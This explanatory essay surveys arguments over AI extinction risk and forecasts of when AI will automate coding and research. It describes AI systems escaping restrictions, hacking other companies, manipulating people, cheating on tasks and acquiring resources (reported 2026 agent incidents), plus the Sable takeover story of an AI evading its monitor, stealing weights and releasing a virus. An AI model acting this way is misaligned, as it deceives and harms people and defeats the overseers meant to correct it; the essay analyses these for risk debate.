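The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected to arguments that rely on a chain of assumptions. In a passage reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". But even a reader who gives each premise only a 60% chance ends up with an 8% chance that the conclusion is true, which is too high to ignore. Alexander makes a similar point about sceptics who add delays,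 such as AI taking decades to arrive and decades more to spread. Even allowing for such delays, he finds it hard to put the chance of the full disaster within ten years below 5–10%.

The premises are not really independent, though. An AI clever enough to beat humanity is probably clever enough to notice when people are testing it, so anyone who accepts the fourth premise has more reason to accept the fifth. This makes the probability that all the premises are true higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

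### How likely people in the community think it is

The economist Tim Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term p(doom) was "suddenly mainstream" by the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, set off the coverage by saying that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes his remark beside a figure from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, which covers a much shorter period and a much wider range of outcomes than death alone.

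| Who | When | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | By December 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills a particular journalist, Kevin Roose |
| MIRI, as Alexander estimates its view | September 2025 | 95–99% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Alexander | 2023 to 2026 | Between 1 in 5 and 1 in 3 | AI causes human extinction; no date |
| Christiano | 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover within a year |
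| Christiano | 2026 | Near 50% | AI takeover within three years if companies take no proactive steps |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | "Maybe 20%" | Within a year, misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

Alexander's range comes from Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker links the one in three figure to an older post and the one in five figure to *My AI Opinions*, which Alexander published in June 2026. Between those two posts, Alexander called himself a "boring moderate" with a figure below 25%. He thinks most people in AI safety would say something like 5, 15 or 30%.

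These people accept much more of the argument than one would guess from their estimates. Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but agree less about whether extinction would follow. The moderates' main objection is to the fifth premise. They expect many competing AIs to improve over several years, and the weaker ones to be similar enough to the stronger ones that researchers can learn from them. Alexander also doubts that humanity will be as helpless in the meantime as MIRI believes.

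Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still take the risk seriously. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be, not because he was as worried as its founder. He notes that cutting the risk by even 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

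### Is there really only one chance?

Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, is a rationalist and takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, which makes her review one of the more damaging ones. She argues that the book leaves out the step its certainty depends on, a takeoff so fast that nothing learned beforehand is of any use. Older versions of the argument relied on this idea. The new book gives it two sentences in the introduction and never defends it, yet both the story in the middle chapters and the claim that humanity gets only one chance depend on it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

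Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He has a point, because even if AI improves smoothly, there will be a first system capable of overpowering humanity, and no earlier system will have had that opportunity. Kraus quotes a similar argument from the book's online supplement, that an AI people can test without risking their lives is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on the earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth.

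But speed still affects what happens before that point. If progress is gradual, some AIs will probably try to seize power too early and fail, and people will find out. The previous generation of AI will also be nearly as capable as the new one, so developers can use it to monitor its successor. Kraus sees no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems too strong to stop, and he suspects that the idea is a generalisation from the jump between chimpanzees and humans. Collier is therefore right that a gradual takeoff removes most of the grounds for near-certainty, although the danger remains.

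Alexander had trouble with the same step. In the book's story, the AI becomes dangerous after its makers discover a way to make it much smarter by running it on many more chips at once. To him, this discovery seemed invented to turn the moderates' story, with its many competing AIs and years of warning, into MIRI's story, where one AI suddenly goes from safe to dangerous. He thought that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a discovery likely, this is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have argued for it. Alexander has argued with them about it before and still doesn't understand why they believe it.

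Much of the hope for the years before superintelligence rests on using AI to do the safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help researchers look inside models, but say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They argue that an AI able to invent a real solution would already be too clever to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus thinks this goes too far, because it would mean that no AI could ever be smart enough to have useful ideas and still be safe enough to work with. It seems hard to rule out a period when AI is both.

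### Is evolution a good model of training?

The prediction that training will produce alien goals relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, but the two processes differ in obvious ways. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution, examine a half-finished animal, devise a test and make changes. AI companies do all this with their models, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Training also adjusts a network's weights directly, whereas evolution could act only on genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself over a lifetime.

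Collier adds that today's AIs learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When they have harmed people, the motives have usually been easy to recognise. For example, some chatbots flatter users into dependence because flattery keeps people using the product. The book's example of an alien personality is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became jealous after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier thinks Sydney resembled a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is not very alien. Developers have also largely solved that problem. By September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, openly hostile behaviour like Sydney's was extremely rare.

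Another of her objections concerns the history of the argument. The book treats the fact that AIs are grown as evidence that their values will be strange. But in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand and still reached the same conclusion, because he thought an AI's values would change abruptly while it improved itself. If the argument really rests on that older reason, it hardly matters how today's systems came about, but if it rests on the newer one, evidence about today's systems ought to count, including evidence that they behave fairly well.

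Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that good behaviour so far is what they would expect. People's taste for sweet things served them well until there were supermarkets. Similarly, an AI could behave well in every situation its makers tried, and show what it wanted only once it had options that no test could offer. Collier herself agrees that techniques that controlled a small model in 2023 may not work on much more capable ones. Unless interpretability improves a great deal, the engineer who pauses training to check on progress can see only what the model does.

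The comparison with evolution shows that a selection process can miss its target badly, and that the miss may stay hidden until circumstances change. But evolution is a single case, and nobody supervised it, so the comparison can't show how often this happens and isn't enough to support a near-certain conclusion.

### Would a superintelligence win?

The book's longest answer, as Alexander summarises it, is a story about an AI called Sable. While working on difficult mathematics, Sable starts thinking in a language that the smaller AI monitoring it can't follow. It passes its goals on to the weaker version that its makers sell to the public. Copies of this version find one another, steal Sable's weights and run them on computers rented with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it still needs people to keep the power on. It releases a virus that seems like a mild cold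 but causes cancer a month later, and people desperate for cures give it more and more computing power to search for them. Eventually it has enough to work out how to make itself smarter without losing its goals, and it becomes a full superintelligence. With robots or nanotechnology to do the work, it no longer needs people, and it either kills them directly or lets them die as a side effect of its factories.

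Kraus points out that many of these steps depend on carelessness. Better security at the company would have made the weights harder to steal, and better security at biology laboratories would have made the virus harder to produce. Cheap, fast language models could read everything a suspect AI writes. There might also be billions of other capable AIs, some of them on our side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on our side either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave us out. Kraus replies that alignment wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

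He also finds the setting implausible. When the story opens, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was unproved when the book came out. Yet its makers do no serious safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect public alarm to achieve little, because humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

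Something like that opening scene has since happened. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that ranks with the Riemann hypothesis. Companies were testing their models by then, and outsiders were investigating when things went wrong, so Kraus was right that the book understated how vigilant people would be. But some of the investigators' findings, described below, raised doubts about how closely the companies were watching their models.

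### Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

Pinker's doubts begin earlier in the argument. He accepts that AI poses real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including the one where an AI turns our bodies into paperclips. In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward put-downs instead of finding the truth, and gave his arguments in writing. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker responded at much greater length on 23 November.

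Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a scale of power running from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that his argument doesn't depend on such a scale. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. AIs that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either.

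Alexander has the better argument here. Even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, a machine that beat us at all of them would still be dangerous. Pinker's point does have some force against the assumption that a machine with brilliant results in mathematics must be equally brilliant at manipulating people or running a war, because correlated skills needn't improve at the same speed. Robbins (2026) puts the right question to Alexander, "Smarter at what?", in the subtitle of *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange.

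Pinker has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In his view, humans want to dominate one another because they evolved by competing, and a machine designed by engineers has no such history. He considers intelligence separate from motivation, so he sees no reason for an intelligent tool to start wanting power.

Yudkowsky gave up his early optimism about superintelligence for much the same reason. The extinction argument relies on instrumental convergence rather than a lust for power. The theorem-proving AI takes the computers because it needs them. Pinker's objection therefore doesn't apply to the argument as Yudkowsky and Soares state it. To answer their argument, he would have to show that engineers can give an AI the goals they intend, or limit how far it pursues its goals.

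According to Robbins, Pinker's stronger point is that an AI which needs people to make its chips and generate its electricity has a reason to keep them alive, while Alexander expects people to hand over that work themselves. In both Sable's story and *AI 2027*, the AI depends on people at first and waits until it can manage without them. This dependence protects people only until machines can maintain themselves, which could take a long time.

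Pinker says that any intelligence is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting. However fast an AI thinks, it can't deduce how a new virus will behave in people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments matter but expect a superintelligence to need far fewer of them. According to Kraus, they think it would get more out of existing data, run better simulations, allow wide safety margins for what it didn't know, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could speed up progress a great deal but doubts that an AI that was only moderately superhuman could easily develop microscopic self-replicating factories, one of the inventions in the book's story.

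How much the need for experiments protects us depends on what a takeover would require. It is a serious obstacle to exotic new weapons but does much less to prevent theft, hacking, blackmail or persuasion, which people already know how to do and which make up most of what Sable does early in the story. Mathematics needs no laboratory, which may be part of why AI has advanced so quickly there.

The two men also disagree about whether anyone should put a number on the risk. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such probabilities as "moods with decimal points", which fairly describes the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave Roose. But a decision about whether to allow a technology depends on how likely it is to do harm, and someone who won't give a number still has to act as if that likelihood were high or low.

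### Misbehaving agents in 2026

When the book came out, most of the evidence about misaligned AI came from chatbots that flattered, made things up or occasionally encouraged suicidal thoughts. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe much more evidence from the following year. AI agents inside OpenAI began breaking out of their restrictions in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI gave an account only at the end of July, and in August METR's investigation showed that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and they had looked into what would happen to them when a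 run ended.

This supports the premise that training produces behaviour nobody chose, because no one at OpenAI wanted its agents to hack another company. It also gives some support to instrumental convergence. The agents didn't need to be given power as a goal to seek computing resources and internet access, which are useful for almost anything. As far as the reports show, they sought these for ordinary purposes, such as finishing a task by cheating.

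The incidents give less support to the idea that the agents' deeper goals were alien. An agent whose training rewarded high scores has an understandable motive to cheat, as does a student taking a test. We can't tell from them whether such an agent has a lasting goal that it would still pursue if it controlled the world, or only a bad habit that training has reinforced.

The agents lost, because people found them and shut them down. People then had another try, as the moderates predict. According to the fifth premise, this will not happen with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that systems this weak would be unstoppable, so the agents' failures don't refute them. Still, they were warning shots of the kind that a sudden takeoff would not allow.

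In *P(doom)*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) sensibly distinguishes today's agents, which he considers a nuisance that people can switch off once they find them, from an agent that would break into a company's core systems and copy its own weights elsewhere to survive. He doesn't think we are close to the second kind. But he worries that OpenAI and Anthropic now operate on such a scale that they can be completely unaware of what their systems are doing. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards Kraus would use against a real Sable, and in the summer of 2026 it failed for weeks against agents far from superintelligent.

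### The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose

If the first failure would leave no chance to try again, no amount of care makes development safe enough, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop it. They propose that the leading countries sign a treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence everywhere. Inspectors would monitor large collections of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because it would let people train more capable AI with fewer chips.

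They propose enforcing the ban through the usual steps of arms control, ending if necessary in military strikes on the data centres of a country that refused to comply, even if that country threatened nuclear war. They expect the ban to last for decades and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that cleverer people can work on alignment.

Collier shows that this plan depends closely on the disputed premises. A limit as low as eight chips makes sense if a single AI could improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware hardly mattered. If progress is gradual and depends on huge data centres, a much looser limit would catch anything dangerous. She says mainstream safety organisations think that no one could implement the proposal and that it would wreck the world economy if someone did.

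Alexander thinks the plan is about right for people who believe what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But he complains that they write at length about how inspections would work, something countries have already managed with nuclear weapons, and too little about how to persuade those countries to sign. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly ask politicians to say publicly that they would stop if others did.

He also discusses the worry that people have heard alarms like this before. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But in early 2020, commentators dismissed warnings about COVID as speculative while the virus was already spreading beyond control. He knows of no simple rule for telling false alarms from real ones. Still, he thinks waiting to see is an especially bad idea with superintelligence, since people might not be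 able to respond once it had arrived.

By November 2026 people who wanted a halt were arguing about how to get one. Alexander supported a global pause but objected to campaigns that mainly urge companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He added that the practical differences between them were smaller than they might first appear.

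## The case that AI will soon outdo human experts

The extinction argument does not include a date. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate one. Its forecasters have published several revisions to their estimates, which make it easier to see what those estimates depend on.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, a story Kokotajlo and Alexander published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain as AI automates coding, then AI research, then everything else. OpenBrain's AIs begin as useful assistants. With their help, the company makes in a week the algorithmic progress that would otherwise take a week and a half, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasts. In March 2027 OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

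Besides writing code, AI research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the forecasters call research taste. By the middle of 2027 OpenBrain's AIs do most of this work too, and research goes ten times as fast as it would without them. The AIs build Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

By then the United States and China are racing each other, and attempts to keep the AIs aligned look shaky. The story has two endings, depending on what governments do. In one, AI kills everyone. The other is not a utopia. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that if alignment succeeds, power will by default go to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and US officials, who will disagree too much to be crushingly dictatorial.

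Each step in the story needs its own argument. Coding comes first because a computer can check whether code works, so companies can train AI on huge numbers of coding problems. The argument for the step from coding to research is weaker. 80,000 Hours points out that most staff at AI companies are not software engineers, so even if coding became free and instant, research might speed up only modestly before something else held it back. Tadepalli doubts the last step, because it may need data from outside AI research. In the story, the AIs get past both obstacles within months.

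The authors' own median forecasts were later than the story's dates. While they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the original dates because 2027 was still his single most likely year and because changing them would have been annoying. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a four in five chance of slower progress.

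### titotal's critique of the first model

The story AI 2027 came with a forecasting model meant to show why its date was plausible. The simpler of the model's two methods starts from AI's time horizon at 80% success, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumes that it doubles about every four and a half months. It then calculates when the horizon will reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. Nobody knew what that length was. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

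In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long attack on the model. The most damaging part concerned the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave a weight of about 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

So the horizon doubles infinitely many times in under four years, whatever its starting length. When one reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

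The curve labelled "exponential" bent upwards as well, because the model added a speed-up for AI's help with research. titotal ran this speed-up backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

titotal also complained that guesses were doing most of the work. The forecasters preferred their second method, which they described as starting from an extrapolation of scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. In the code, however, each forecaster simply entered a date by which AI would match the best humans on the test. Lifland said that the extrapolation had informed those entries. Nor could the data settle which curve was right. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030,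 and the other reached a few months.

Lifland and his co-authors replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted that a bug had caused most of the trouble with running the model backwards, and they paid titotal $500. Fixing that bug alone moved the median nine months later. After they had dealt with all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small changes of their own, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

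They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it even more weight. They argued that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential. They also argued that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Getting from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and an AI that gets better at these will improve at many long tasks at once.

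The first argument has a gap, which the forecasters mentioned in their original write-up. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, so even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon if it failed more often as tasks got longer. The second argument is plausible, but titotal doubted that it applies to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Even if both arguments are right, they show only that the curve should bend upwards eventually, not that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the bend starts at 15 minutes instead of 15 years.

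The forecasters' broader defence was that everybody has to make assumptions about the future, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". A person choosing whether to go to law school is making an expensive bet on when AGI will arrive, even if she never puts a number on it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants no forecasts at all, but titotal's main objection was that the simulations and charts made the forecast look much better founded than it was. The median moved by more than two years when the forecasters corrected their mistakes, which somewhat supports that objection. Still, a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is alarming, so the corrections were little comfort to anyone who had found the whole idea absurd.

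### How the current model works

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced both methods with a single model, which they introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power that goes into training an AI, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The model repeats a loop:

1. Effective compute determines how capable the AIs are.
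2. More capable AIs do a larger share of the coding and have better research taste.
3. Coding, research taste and the chips available for experiments determine how fast software improves.
4. Better software and additional chips raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters don't know the exact value of any input, so each supplies a range for every one. A computer repeatedly picks values from the ranges, runs the loop, and records when the AIs reach each milestone. The spread of dates is the model's forecast, which each forecaster then adjusts by judgement. In August 2026, for example, Lifland moved his date for coding automation later to allow for unnoticed flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data.

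The forecast also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which the loop can't provide. The forecasters originally based this estimate on time horizons alone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave two reasons for no longer doing so. The first was that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and possibly no finite horizon would be enough. The second was that people disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards, which can change the predicted date enormously. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

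So the forecasters added two more anchors: coding uplift at the leading companies and the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had been growing tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and they guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They like uplift best because it is easier to say how large a speed-up would make a company willing to lose its engineers than how much such a company would earn.

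The three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He was struck by this and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he had chosen the inputs for all three. The forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Working out a date from uplift

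The simplest version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, an uplift of 2x, and that a company would have an Automated Coder when uplift reached 20x. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means that AI isn't helping at all.

Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, and 21 months from mid-August 2026 is May 2028. The general formula is

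months = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)].

Other inputs give very different dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 53 | January 2031 |
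| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |

The target hardly matters, since raising it to 32x, the full model's typical figure, adds less than four months. The starting point matters much more, and in August 2026 nobody knew it with any precision. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between the two results.

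The doubling time is just as uncertain. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That means uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was well ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The eight-month figure in the table is invented, to show the effect of still slower growth.

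This method depends less than the old one on how sharply a curve bends, which answers part of titotal's critique, but it still involves guessing. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. His forecast drew on the full model, in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. It has since moved later and then earlier again. In the table, AGI means TED-AI.

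| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
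| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

AI timelines lengthened in 2025, partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, disappointed people. Many had hoped that training these models on mathematics and code would also make them good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, but it improved only their mathematics and coding. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the models' improvement came from giving them more time to work through problems, and there weren't enough chips in the world to keep increasing that time at the same rate.

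The forecasters had also made mistakes in their first model, such as leaving out the fact that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting this moved their dates one or two years later. Overall, the December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the first model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

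In April 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mostly to new evidence. Recent models had kept improving quickly on METR's tests, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that lower requirement brings his forecast forward by about six months.

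Other forecasters were similarly surprised. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had written the biological anchors report and by then worked at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported that by early March METR had already measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The test had too few long tasks to give a precise estimate at that length, and the true figure could have been from 5 to 66 hours, but she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

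In August 2026, the forecasts moved slightly earlier. The new anchors changed the forecasters' confidence more than their medians. They were still very uncertain: Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their story, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

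In November 2026, the forecasters moved their timelines much earlier. They all came to think that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

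### Why the November forecast changed so much

The forecasters worked out that AI alone had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is a much bigger change than employees working 1.7 times as fast. When they reproduced the trend in *AI 2027* with their current model, the trend reached that speed in about April 2027, so by this measure actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

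They turned this into a date in several ways. Extrapolating from Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Extrapolating from the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2x speed-up in May, that pushed the date back.

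That last method uses a model that had just failed badly. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. One of the main possibilities they raise is that the model misjudged how AI behaves when it is close to being an Automated Coder. AI may also have become a decent judge of experiments sooner than they had assumed, since in a typical simulation that did match the speed-up, it already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

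The forecast also relies on evidence that outsiders can't see. 凤凰网 reports that a public curve supports METR's estimate that test scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence about how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR put AI's share at 80% but called that figure a guess. If the share were 40%, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.4x instead of 1.7x, which would weaken the case for 2027.

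Mowshowitz thought the forecasters were right to revise their forecasts, but that many people should have done so months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing this speed-up. He warned that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift a forecast date a lot. The world is not ahead of *AI 2027* on every measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths in the scenario with those that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long.

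titotal said in 2025 that the forecasters were far too sure of their model, and its failure in November 2026 is further evidence for that. But the first set of errors had made their dates too early, while this one seems to have made them too late. A reader who distrusts the model therefore has no good reason to assume that the truth must be slower.

### Jack Clark's separate case

In May 2026, six months before METR's report, Clark, in *Import AI 455*, reached a similar view without a simulation. He gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to train its own successor with no human involved, and 30% for the end of 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he says that he relied mainly on public information. He looked at tests of the skills that AI research requires and found the same steep rise in nearly all of them:

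| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's internal test | Make training code run faster | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

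On the last of these, a human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. AI did worse at a harder job, training a small language model to do better on other tests. The best AIs scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for human experts.

Clark knows that every one of these tests has flaws, and he relies on the overall trend. His argument also depends on the claim that AI research mostly consists of making a working system bigger, fixing what breaks and making it bigger again. Brilliant ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come only occasionally. An AI with no original ideas could do the routine work, so Clark expects that even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

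He gave 2027 only half the probability of 2028 because of his doubts about AI's creativity. In one project he describes, a team tried a Google model on about 700 open mathematical problems and got 13 solutions, one of which the team thought was interesting. AI has since done much more, including solving the Navier–Stokes problem, so this doubt is weaker than it was in May, at least for mathematics. It is less clear how much skill at proofs helps with choosing experiments, which no computer can check in advance.

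Clark's milestone is easier to reach than the AI Futures Project's. An AI could train its successor unaided and still be a worse researcher than the best humans, in which case a company would have good reason to keep its human staff. Clark says that if no AI has trained its successor unaided by the end of 2028, he will conclude that today's methods have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

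### The call to slow down

Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to stop before reaching the milestone that the group is forecasting. They would prefer the whole industry to pause, with an international agreement to follow. Failing that, they want companies to "pace" the most advanced work, or slow it substantially.

They give two reasons. First, companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a misaligned one would design its successors. Clark, who shares this worry, gives the example of an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate. If its errors build up each time an AI trains its successor, accuracy falls to 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Second, the forecasters think that if an American company trains such an AI soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the finished model.

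Both reasons are stronger if the dates are right, but neither requires 2027 in particular. Mowshowitz, who is less sure of that date, thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it works only if everything happens that year.

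## The case that AI will change the world slowly

The forecasts for 2027 are about what will happen inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor think life outside it would still take decades to change, even if AI methods improved extremely fast.

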